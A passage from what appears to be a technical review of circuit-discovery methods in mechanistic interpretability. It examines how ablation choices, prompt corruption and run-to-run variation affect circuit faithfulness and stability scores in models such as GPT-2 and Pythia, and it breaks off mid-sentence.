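In a trained model, nobody knows the true circuit, so it is hard to tell which of two conflicting scores to believe. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Researchers can read the program to see which information each edge has to carry.

One compiled model, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. One edge runs directly from the input to the model's only active attention head. The head uses this edge only for each character's position.

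Whether this edge belongs in the circuit depends on the patch value. Patching with zeros deletes the positions the head needs and changes the output, so a researcher has to keep the edge. Patching with values resampled from another string of the same length, such as z, w, w, y, x, changes nothing because the positions are the same, so the researcher can drop the edge.

The choice of ablation affects how researchers judge discovery methods. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and a gradient-based score for attention heads on two models, X-Proportion and one that reverses a list. All three methods use or approximate resampled values, but the reference circuit contained the edges needed under zero patching, and none of the methods fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the edges needed under resampling as the reference, all three recovered the circuit perfectly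 on both models.

They had also adapted two of the methods to score edges instead of nodes, so the new reference may not be the only reason those two improved. ACDC already patched edges, so the reference is the more likely explanation for its result. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit, and that overlap with a reference circuit can be misleading if researchers found the reference with a different ablation.

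### The corrupted prompt also sets the task

Even when researchers use resampled values, the circuit they find can depend on how they corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested this on the John and Mary task in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They ran GPT-2 small on corrupted prompts, restored one attention head at a time to its value on the clean prompt, and recorded which heads had an unusually large effect.

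Patching missed most of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output when the second "John" was changed to "Mary", which made John the right answer. When the first two names were instead replaced with random ones, almost every version of the method found all three heads. These results suggest that patching traces whatever information the corruption changes. Changing the second "John" highlights the heads that work out which name to give, while changing the first two names highlights the heads that carry those names.

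Zhang and Nanda also compared adding noise to the word's vector with replacing names. When they measured the effect on the probability of the right name, each technique detected six of the 13 heads they were looking for, but not the same six. Adding noise also made a head that Wang and colleagues had found helpful look harmful.

A different task does not seem to explain this, because the noise disrupted how the model normally solves the problem. On clean prompts, the name-copying heads put 58% of their attention on the right name. When the names were replaced, the heads kept this pattern but switched the roles of the two names. With noise, they split their attention between the names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention brought back the full logit difference after a name replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend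 replacing words whenever a suitable replacement exists. Apparently, an ablation can not only test a different task but also fail to test any task well.

### What the benchmarks fixed

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a shared benchmark for circuit discovery, and had to choose one ablation. They write that the corrupted input "defines the task to a large extent", so they give each prompt a fixed corrupted partner and score all circuits with activations from it. The benchmark covers the John and Mary task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that a 2025 competition adopted the same scoring.

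The benchmark also changes the zero point of the score. If $m$ is the logit difference, $\mathcal{C}$ the circuit, $\mathcal{N}$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component patched, the score is

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3. If the corrupted prompt gives the model no preference between the names, $m(\varnothing)$ is 0 and the circuit scores 75%, the same as under Wang and colleagues' formula. If the corrupted prompt reverses the answer, $m(\varnothing)$ might be −4, and the circuit scores $7/8$, or 87.5%. Using $m(\varnothing)$ as the zero point would also help with the sports circuit, where a useless circuit scores 33% or 0% depending on the patch value.

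Mueller and colleagues compare discovery methods by computing $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measuring the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1, so an area of 0 is best. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 with values from the corrupted prompts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with constants optimised to do the least damage. Randomly ranked edges scored 0.75. EAP did better with corrupted-prompt values than with means on all 11 combinations of model and task where the benchmark compares them.

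Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the benchmark scores circuits with the same kind of patch value. One result from their paper supports that explanation. They trained a model to implement a known circuit and measured how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above all others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measure uses no ablation to score the circuit. EAP did slightly better on it with means (0.78) than with corrupted-prompt values (0.73). The difference is small and comes from a single model, but corrupted-prompt values no longer have the large advantage they had in the other comparisons.

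Other researchers still score circuits with mean ablation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it in all its experiments, including those on edges. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also uses it, and its early experiments give a reason to distrust high scores from resampled values. Such scores were much easier to achieve, but the circuits were unsatisfying on inspection. Mean ablation led to much more complete circuits. This fits the view that the choice of ablation determines which task the circuit is scored on, since a corrupted prompt lets the rest of the model keep supplying whatever the original and corrupted prompts share.

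### Re-scoring circuits since 2024

The largest drops appear in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which used ACDC with resampled values to find circuits in five Pythia models. The task was to repeat the word that had followed the same five words earlier in the prompt. With resampled values on the edges outside the circuit, the circuits gave the right word on 42% of prompts in the smallest model and on 88–96% in the other four. When mean values were used on those edges instead, the same circuits' accuracy fell to between 14% and 68%, and with zeros it was close to chance in the larger models.

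Whether the test kept individual edges or whole components clean mattered as much as the patch value. The paper scored the edges that ACDC had selected under every condition, once with only those edges left clean and once with every outgoing edge of the same components left clean. Accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher in the second test. Miller and colleagues found the opposite on the John and Mary circuit, where patching edges gave higher scores than patching nodes. The metrics may explain part of the difference. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but a circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's when researchers cut connections that had reduced it.

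The paper's main conclusion was less sensitive to the ablation. The paper had searched for separate circuits for common and rare words, and edges found for only one group helped nearly as much on the others. With resampled values, they helped 81–97% as much on other groups as on their own, and with means, 66–96%. The paper attributes the small advantage on the edges' own group to resampling, mainly because this advantage shrank to at most 1.2 percentage points of accuracy with zeros. But the larger models were close to chance with zeros, which left little room for an advantage. The paper's other reason is that the advantage was not statistically significant with means, yet in the three largest models it was larger with means (5 to 7 points) than with resampled values (2 to 3 points).

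Zero ablation can also make a set of components look better than it is. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) re-scored sets of attention heads in Llama models using zeros instead of means and found that the results varied more. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a comparison set scored higher than the circuit on several languages, although removing that set from the model did much less harm than removing the circuit. The paper's explanation is that zero ablation may also disable heads that interfere with the right answer.

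Several studies found more stable results, most of them by removing the circuit and leaving everything else intact. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They measured how much more accuracy fell when they removed a circuit than when they removed a random set of similar components. For EAP-IG circuits made of heads and MLPs, the average extra loss was 56% of the model's accuracy when they replaced the components' outputs with zeros and 59% when they used means. Across pairs of tasks and circuits, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation were closely correlated (r = 0.97). Results for circuits made of individual neurons were somewhat less stable, with a correlation of 0.80 or 0.86 depending on the discovery method.

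*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples to add one to every sum. When the researchers removed a small set of attention heads, the model returned to ordinary addition on every test, whether they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, means or values chosen for each prompt.

These tests may be more stable because they replace fewer activations. The choice of substitute values matters more when most of the network runs on them. Li and Subramani built their circuits from the top-scoring tenth of components on each prompt, whereas the circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* left 69% to 97% of all edges to be patched.

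But the number of replaced components cannot fully explain why scores depend on the patch values. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find the backup heads in GPT-2 small by ablating one head at a time. The ranking scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampled values, 0.70 with noise and 0.75 with means, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's own method, which accounts for the fact that backup heads matter once other heads are gone, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four. Some of the sensitivity to patch values may therefore come from testing heads under the wrong conditions, such as ablating a backup head while the head it backs up still works.

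*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched a protein language model, which processes chains of amino acids instead of words, for circuits that detect repeated segments. The study corrupted the inputs in four ways and tested circuits found with one kind of corruption on the others. It concluded that the choice of corruption affected how compact the circuits were more than it affected the underlying mechanism.

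### Fragile scores or different tasks?

The changes in score can be interpreted in two ways. The scores may be fragile, in which case the 87% may depend as much on the experimenters' settings as on the circuit. Or each ablation may define a different task, with each score correct for its own task. Miller and colleagues argue for both interpretations, since they say the metrics are not robust but also treat the choice of ablation as part of the task.

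Each reading fits some of the choices. Using zeros instead of other values mostly changes the task, and in X-Proportion anyone who reads the program can predict the difference. The order of averaging and dividing and the number of prompts behind a mean don't define a task in any useful sense, so a score that depends on them is unreliable. The difference between means and resampled values is harder to classify. Both preserve the sentence template and remove the original names, so they should pose nearly the same task, but the John and Mary circuit scored lower with resampled values, possibly because they also insert the wrong names, which the circuit has to override.

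Patching robustness requires a circuit to match the model for every patch value that inputs in a chosen region can produce. If each ablation sets its own task, a claim of patching robustness has to specify those inputs, because they determine what the circuit must do by itself. Zeros and averages are usually not among the permitted values, since there may be no single input that produces them. When they are not, scores under zero or mean ablation neither refute nor support the claim. In X-Proportion, for example, the circuit without the positional edge fails under zero ablation, but it matches the model for every patch value that a string of the same length can produce, so it is fully patching-robust over those strings.

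The fragile reading is a more serious problem for patching robustness if it holds among resampled values. Suppose the John and Mary circuit stays within tolerance of the model when the patch comes from the sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi, but not when it comes from a sentence with three other names. That one failure would refute patching robustness over any set of prompts that contains both sentences. The published comparisons don't settle whether this happens, because they mostly average over many clean prompts and don't report how the result for one clean prompt varies with its corrupted partner. Researchers could test this with little compute. Testing a thousand partners for one clean prompt would take about 2,000 runs of the model, because each partner needs one run to store its activations and another to patch them in.

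*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) makes a similar comparison on a small scale. It keeps a set of heads fixed and measures how the reported effect changes when those heads are removed or patched in either direction, without assuming that one circuit is right for all of these interventions.

A much wider test draws the complement's activations from ordinary text of the kind the model was trained on. This is part of causal scrubbing, a strict procedure that swaps in any activations that should make no difference if the researchers' explanation is right. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that this part alone was much harder to satisfy than a test that replaces activations with their means. But random text removes the sentence template along with the names, so a circuit that fails this test may still be robust to every change of names.

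## Does the same method find the same circuit twice?

Miller and colleagues kept each circuit fixed and changed how they scored it. Researchers can also run the search again, on new prompts or with slightly different settings, and check whether it returns the same components. In language models it often doesn't. This makes it hard to name the heads and connections behind a behaviour, but it does not prove that any of the circuits is unfaithful, because two circuits with different components can reproduce the model's output equally well.

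### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

Suppose one run keeps edges 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another keeps 3, 4, 5 and 6. The two circuits share two of the six distinct edges, so the index is 0.33, although half of each circuit appears in the other. In general, two circuits of equal size that share a fraction $p$ of their edges have an index of $p/(2-p)$. An index of 0.80 means they share 89% of their edges, and 0.56 means they share 72%.

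The index also depends on circuit size. A 10-edge circuit that lies inside a 28-edge one scores 0.36. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. Two independent random selections of half a graph's edges score about 0.33, while two selections of 1% score about 0.005.

### Resampled and rephrased prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran EAP-IG many times on GPT-2 small and on Llama-3.2-1B with and without instruction tuning. They used the John and Mary task, the task with years, and subject-verb agreement, in which the model must choose the verb form that matches a singular or plural noun.

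They varied the prompts in three ways. First, they used the bootstrap, drawing prompts at random with replacement from the original dataset to make 100 datasets. A bootstrap dataset of the original size repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the original ones. They also generated new prompts from the same kind of source, and they rephrased the existing ones. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. Its last two columns give the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the model's.

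| Task and model | Bootstrap | New prompts | Rephrased | Error, bootstrap | Error, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% | 24% |
| Years, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% | 18% |
| John and Mary, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% | 15% |
| John and Mary, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% | 22% |
| John and Mary, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% | 3% |
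| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 80% | 77% |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 75% | 74% |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 8% | 6% |

Méloux and colleagues report averages of 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for new prompts and 0.80 for rephrasing. The rephrasing average excludes subject-verb agreement, which they did not rephrase. For the five combinations tested in all three ways, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

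Oddly, the bootstrap comes out lowest. It is meant to imitate collecting new prompts from the same source, so the first two columns should be similar. The errors differ too. On the John and Mary task in Llama, circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in one experiment and 15% in the other. The two experiments may have started from datasets of different sizes or with different contents. If so, we can't conclude from the table that resampling changes circuits more than rephrasing does.

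Four of the bootstrap rows also describe circuits that disagreed with the model on most prompts. It is not surprising that a search returns different edges each time if none of the circuits it finds work. GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task is a better test, because its circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts. Their index of 0.67 means that two runs shared about 80% of their edges.

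The perfect overlap in the last row needs checking. For those circuits, the paper reports a KL divergence from the model of exactly zero, which would mean identical outputs, but also an error of 8%.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Of the eight combinations in the table, only this last one passes.

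### Changing the settings

The same prompts can also give different circuits when the method's settings change. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, on the task with years, one version of EAP-IG summed each edge's scores over the prompts, patched with means, and found 28 edges. Another version took the median of the scores, patched with values from corrupted prompts, and found 10. The two circuits shared three edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. Their errors were 19% and 20%.

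These look like two almost unrelated circuits that are equally faithful, but the errors are weak evidence for this. On the John and Mary task in the same model, a circuit with three edges and one with twelve both had an error of 69%, as would happen if neither had much effect. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare each circuit's error with the error from patching every edge in the model.

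For GPT-2 small on the task with years, Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts and several settings at once and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges (1.4%) appeared in any of them, but the circuits varied a lot within that set. About half of the 464 edges appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30%. The paper reports that seven appeared in more than 80%, though its own list of the most frequent edges has only four.

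They also corrupted inputs by adding noise to the word vectors, increasing its strength in nine steps from 0.01 to 5. The selected edges changed with the strength of the noise, and the overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2. Noise strength can take any value in a continuous range, but researchers usually report a circuit found at just one.

### Borderline edges

An edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt, even when researchers measure it exactly. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. They conclude that this variation makes the averages across prompts, and therefore the circuits, unreliable.

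Averaging removes much of this variation, however. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, and the average over 1,000 has one of about 3%. An error of 3% matters only for edges whose scores are very close to the cut-off. Suppose researchers keep the top 500 edges, and the scores of the 100 edges around the cut-off are so similar that chance decides which 50 of them are included. Two runs will then share about 475 edges, for an index of 0.90. The index would fall to 0.56 only if more than half of the circuit were borderline in this way.

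*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives direct evidence that unstable edges are borderline ones. The paper ran ACDC on separate groups of prompts, then ranked the edges by a different method, EAP-IG. Edges that ACDC chose for every group ranked well inside the cut-off for a circuit of the same size, at 0.39 to 0.50 times the cut-off rank, while edges it chose for only one group ranked at or beyond the cut-off, at 1.1 to 3.3 times.

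A better scoring rule can reduce the variation. Wu and colleagues compared CEAP with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. From about 10,000 examples of each task, they drew four sets of 1,000, found a circuit for each set, and calculated the index for all six pairs. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's. Both methods used 200 steps along the path, so a finer path does not explain this result. CEAP's circuits were also about as faithful as EAP-IG's, which rules out the possibility that CEAP was stable because it returned the same edges for every task.

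Wu and colleagues compared only four circuits per condition. They ran the comparison separately for each sentence template because they had found that changing the template can alter the circuit far more than drawing new prompts does.

### Different templates, different circuits

To show this, they took 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in various templates and used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt. They made the circuits large enough to recover a share of the model's behaviour that was, on average, within 20 percentage points of 100%. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits for prompts in the same group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

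The circuits may differ between the two groups because only one group requires the model to move information between positions, though this is only a guess from the templates. In prompts like "The teachers the parent", where the next word could be "likes", only the last noun differs between the clean and corrupted versions. The model therefore already has the information about whether that noun is singular or plural at the position where it makes its prediction. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the noun that matters is near the beginning, so attention heads have to carry that information forward. The noun that changes is the last word in 6 of the 15 pairs of templates, and the explanation depends on these 6 pairs forming one of the two groups.

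Wu and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on one of these two prompts works on the other. The circuit for the senators prompt had 712 edges and the one for the teachers prompt had 754. They shared 164 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.126. That is about ten times as many shared edges as expected by chance, but less than a quarter of either circuit.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
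|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

Each number is the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones. The teachers' circuit worked fairly well on the senators, but the senators' circuit made the model favour the wrong verb form on the teachers (−0.22). Wu and colleagues describe this as pushing the model the opposite way from what was intended. A simpler explanation may be that the circuit carried no useful information. Everything outside the circuit takes its values from the corrupted prompt, for which the other verb form is right, so such a circuit would also give a negative number. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing −0.22 with the full model's result on the corrupted prompt.

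Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits on the John and Mary task, though these were less faithful. In GPT-2 small, even circuits with 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the graph, had an average shortfall or excess of at least 20 points. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites similar work by Franco and colleagues, who traced information without patching. They found that circuits for single prompts on the John and Mary task fall into families that depend on the template in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

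This result may be compatible with the high overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found after rephrasing. They compared circuits from whole datasets, in which the effects of different wordings can average out, and they did not rephrase the agreement task, where Wu and colleagues found the clearest split. An average over a mixture of templates can be stable even if the model handles each template differently. In that case, the reported circuit would combine several mechanisms, and its composition would depend on how many prompts researchers took from each template.

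Wu and colleagues argue that because people can phrase a task in endless ways, a circuit covering all of them may be unattainable, and researchers cannot reliably predict what changing a circuit will do on a new template. The first claim goes further than their evidence on agreement, since their 30 templates produced only two groups and a new template might well belong to one of them. The second claim is harder to dispute, because there is no established way to tell in advance which group a new template will join.

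They also checked whether sparse models, which are trained to have few nonzero weights, use one circuit for all templates. On a task about closing quotation marks in Python code, circuits for different templates had an average overlap index of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a dense model with similar prediction loss. On a task about "else" and "elif", both models averaged 0.39. Overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but so did overlap between the circuits for the two tasks, so the sparser models may have reused the same components regardless of task.

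### When different circuits do the same thing

Differences in structure are easy to measure, but they don't show whether two circuits work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this by keeping the task and sentence structure fixed and changing only how common the words were. For its word-repetition task, the paper divided words into four groups by their frequency in the training data, added a mixed group, and ran ACDC three times per group on fresh prompts. Across five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits.

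| Model | Overlap, same word group | Overlap, different word groups | Accuracy kept by edges found for all five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% |

In the largest model, two circuits from the same word group shared only about 56% of their edges, and two from different groups shared roughly 54%. Almost all of the difference between the circuits for rare and common words is therefore variation between runs. The remaining gap between same-group and different-group overlap is small but statistically reliable in every model.

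The paper then tested each circuit on prompts that had not been used to find it. A circuit's accuracy on another run's prompts from the same word group was within 2% of its accuracy on its own, even in the model where only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs. Edges found for only one word group helped nearly as much on the other groups. Edges found for at least three of the five groups were enough to match the full circuits almost exactly in every model except the smallest. The paper concludes that the circuits differ in structure but implement one mechanism.

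To check whether these tests could detect two mechanisms in one model, the paper trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, removing attention heads hurt performance on the first rule and removing MLPs hurt performance on the second, so the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule had an average index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges found for only one rule did not improve performance on the other. The tests can therefore detect a separation this sharp, though the mechanisms in a pretrained model might differ less.

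Another test is less convincing than it looks. The paper replaced the activations at the last position of one prompt with those from a prompt in another word group and checked whether the model then gave the second prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time. But this result is for the layer where the swap worked best, which in two of those models was the last layer or very near it. By then the model has largely settled on its answer, so swapping the activations would probably carry the answer across however the model had worked it out.

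Some differences between the circuits do affect their outputs. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were right on 92% of prompts with common words, while circuits found on common words were right on only 72% of prompts with rarer ones. The paper attributes this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. Still, a researcher who searched only with common words would have reported a circuit missing something the model needs for rarer ones. In the four larger models, one circuit in a pair was right and the other wrong on 7–22% of prompts, so circuits with equal average accuracy can still differ on many individual prompts. Circuits for different word groups disagreed slightly less often than circuits for the same group, so word frequency does not explain these disagreements.

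The paper repeated the main comparisons on subject-verb agreement, with nouns of different frequencies. The circuits again differed about as much between runs as between word groups, and edges found for one group gave 94–99% as much benefit on the others. These results don't contradict those of Wu and colleagues, because changing a noun's frequency leaves it in the same place in the sentence, whereas changing the template can move it.

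### More than one right answer

Part of the variation comes from having too few prompts, and more data would reduce it. Another part would remain even with unlimited data, because several circuits can fit the model's behaviour equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it.

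Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied non-identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they trained small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are only true or false, and listed every explanation that met the usual criteria. They found many circuits with zero error, several interpretations for a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. When a Boolean function has only a few inputs, researchers can test a circuit on every combination of them, so non-identifiability is a separate problem from leaving some cases untested.

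The earlier toy network with output $\min(1, a+b)$ has the same property, since $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ both match it perfectly on the tested inputs and their Jaccard index is zero. Neither is the only circuit, so a full description of the network has to mention both.

According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Sun showed that how stable a model's circuits are across instances of a task predicts how well the model generalises, but did not test whether dissimilar circuits also compute different things. Sun's "soft circuits" have no cut-off, so a tiny change in an edge's score can't add it to the circuit or remove it. This removes one cause of the instability in the other studies.

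### Stability and faithfulness need separate tests

If two circuits both stay within a tolerance δ of the model over a whole region, their outputs differ by at most 2δ there, however few edges they share. Two runs can therefore find circuits with little overlap that are both faithful on every input in the region. If the circuits' outputs differ by more than 2δ on some input, at least one of them is unfaithful on that input.

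In the network $\min(1, a+b)$, suppose that on a nearby input $a$ falls to 0.4 while $b$ stays at 1. The model still outputs 1. With the missing component patched to zero, the circuit $\{b\}$ also outputs 1, but $\{a\}$ outputs 0.4. The two circuits agreed perfectly on the tested inputs, but researchers whose search happened to return $\{a\}$ have a circuit that fails on this one. Running the search several times and comparing the circuits' outputs on new inputs could reveal the disagreement. A low Jaccard index alone would not show it, because the index is zero for these two circuits whether or not their outputs ever differ.

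Researchers sometimes combine several runs by keeping only the edges that most runs found, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends. This removes edges that appeared by chance, but it can also remove components that can replace one another. If the toy network had a third such component, three runs might each keep a different one, and a majority vote would keep none. A similar problem occurred in Pythia-1.4B, where the edges found for all five word groups kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Keeping the edges found for at least three of the five groups avoided the problem there, but researchers have to test a combined circuit to know whether it has lost needed components.

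Even a highly stable circuit can fail on nearby inputs. In the earlier network $f(x) = x + 10\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, researchers who draw inputs from between 0.90 and 0.98 will find the circuit $\{h_1\}$ every time, however many inputs they use. The Jaccard index between any two runs will therefore be 1, even though the circuit fails at 1.03. Repeated searches can find this failure only if some of them use inputs outside this range.

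## Does a good average hide failures on single inputs?

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its average score over many prompts. That average can be perfect even if the circuit doesn't match the model on any single prompt. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on each of four prompts, and the circuit gives these invented results:

| Prompt | Model | Circuit | Share recovered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
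| 1 | 4 | 9 | 225% | +5 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | −25% | −5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 150% | +2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 50% | −2 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |

The circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference on average, but it picks the wrong name on prompt 2 and would fail a tolerance of 1 on all four prompts. The average absolute gap is 3.5, which reveals these errors.

A low average KL divergence can hide a rare failure, even though the divergence is never negative and errors therefore can't cancel. If the divergence is 0 on 999 prompts and 10 on one, the average is only 0.01.

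### How much scores vary between prompts

Miller and colleagues scored the John and Mary circuit on single prompts, using mean values for the heads outside it. The scores of the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, which is about 1.8 logits for a prompt with the model's average logit difference of 3.56. Outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The probability the documentation circuit assigned to the right answer also varied a lot between prompts.

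They argue that a good circuit's scores should have low variance as well as a good average. Otherwise, its components may have been chosen partly because scores far above 100% offset scores below zero.

Some of the variation is systematic. For example, scores are higher for sentences in which the repeated name comes first. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also found that circuits for single prompts on this task cluster by sentence format, so one circuit for all formats could fit some of them better than others.

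### Searching for the worst prompts

Researchers can also look for the prompts on which a circuit does worst. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for the John and Mary circuit, the documentation circuit and a circuit for the years task. They patched the edges outside each circuit with resampled values and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's.

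They drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts per task and tested all million pairs. The two prompts in a pair could differ in details that the original tests had kept the same, such as the place and the object in the John and Mary sentences. They argue that this is acceptable because Wang and colleagues' explanation of the circuit doesn't depend on the place or the object. They also tested a million pairs in which those details matched.

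| Circuit | Pairing | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| John and Mary | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Documentation | free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Documentation | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Years | free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Years | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model is certain of a word, a divergence of $D$ means the circuit gives that word a probability of $e^{-D}$. For the matched John and Mary prompts, that probability would be 55% at the average divergence and about 0.015% at the worst. With free pairing, it would be only 0.6% even at the average divergence, so the average doesn't hide the problem.

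The free-pairing figures need rechecking. Two of the ten worst John and Mary pairs listed in the paper have reported divergences above 13, even though the circuit's most likely word is the right name. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the circuit's most likely token always has a probability of at least 1 in 50,257. If the full model is nearly certain of the same token, as it appears to be in both cases, the divergence can't be much more than $\ln 50{,}257$, or 10.8. The listed matched pairs don't have this problem, but they use a different sentence template from the free pairs, so wording may explain part of the difference between the two rows.

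The matched pairs give clearer evidence of failure. In the worst pair listed, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob gives somebody a necklace. The model's logit for Stephen is at least 3.4 higher than its logit for Jacob, while the circuit's logit for Jacob is at least 6.6 higher than its logit for Stephen. In all ten listed pairs, the model gives the right name and the circuit gives the repeated one. Three of the ten corrupted sentences contain the repeated name, which may have contributed to the error, but the other seven don't.

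Seven of the ten sentences mention a kiss or a necklace, only two of the eight objects in the dataset. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed a similar pattern with free pairing and suggest that some components outside the circuit are active only in romantic sentences. Such components would resemble $h_2$ in the earlier toy network, which was inactive on every tested input. In the matched pairs, though, the corrupted sentence mentions the same object, so a component that responded only to the object would keep its value after patching. These failures seem to require a component whose value depends on both the object and the names, and no one has identified one.

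The lists also show that a circuit's answer to a clean prompt can depend on the corrupted prompt paired with it. For a sentence in which Justin gives a kiss, one circuit's top word was "them" with three corrupted prompts and "Erica", the right answer, with a fourth. For one documentation prompt, the other circuit's top word was "port", "file" or "item", depending on the corrupted prompt, while the model's was "port". These answers came from a separate run, so the problem with the free-pairing divergences does not necessarily affect them. If faithfulness requires the circuit to give the model's answer, neither circuit is patching-robust over a set of prompts that includes these corrupted ones.

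The circuit for years did much better. In the worst matched pair, a sentence starting with the year 1520, the model's top choice for the end year was 30 and the circuit's was 21, both of which are allowed. This divergence was 8.5 standard deviations above the circuit's average, close to the 9.2 of the documentation circuit's worst case. Distance from the average is therefore a poor measure of how serious a failure is.

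The search sampled prompts at random and didn't optimise them to cause errors. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove that a large enough independent sample gives a reliable upper bound on a chosen percentile of the divergence, such as the 99th. A bound on the 99th percentile still allows arbitrarily large errors in the remaining 1%. A longer search could find worse pairs among the same names, places and objects, and the sample contains no evidence about objects outside the dataset.

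### Choosing between circuits by their scores

A faithfulness score can also lead researchers to choose the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran discovery methods 30 times per task with different random seeds, using 100 prompts per run, then compared circuits of equal size from the same method. In some pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on held-out behaviour, so researchers choosing by score would have discarded the better circuit even though the method had found it.

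In one group of these comparisons, which used zero patching, when the score ranked a pair of circuits wrongly, the circuit with the better score had held-out performance an average of 11.75 percentage points lower than the other. This average doesn't measure how often the score ranks pairs wrongly.

### When the model's own effect is tiny

Wu and colleagues argue that extreme scores on single prompts are mostly harmless, because they come from how researchers define the score. Write $Q$ for the change in a metric when the input goes from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. They define a circuit's unfaithfulness as

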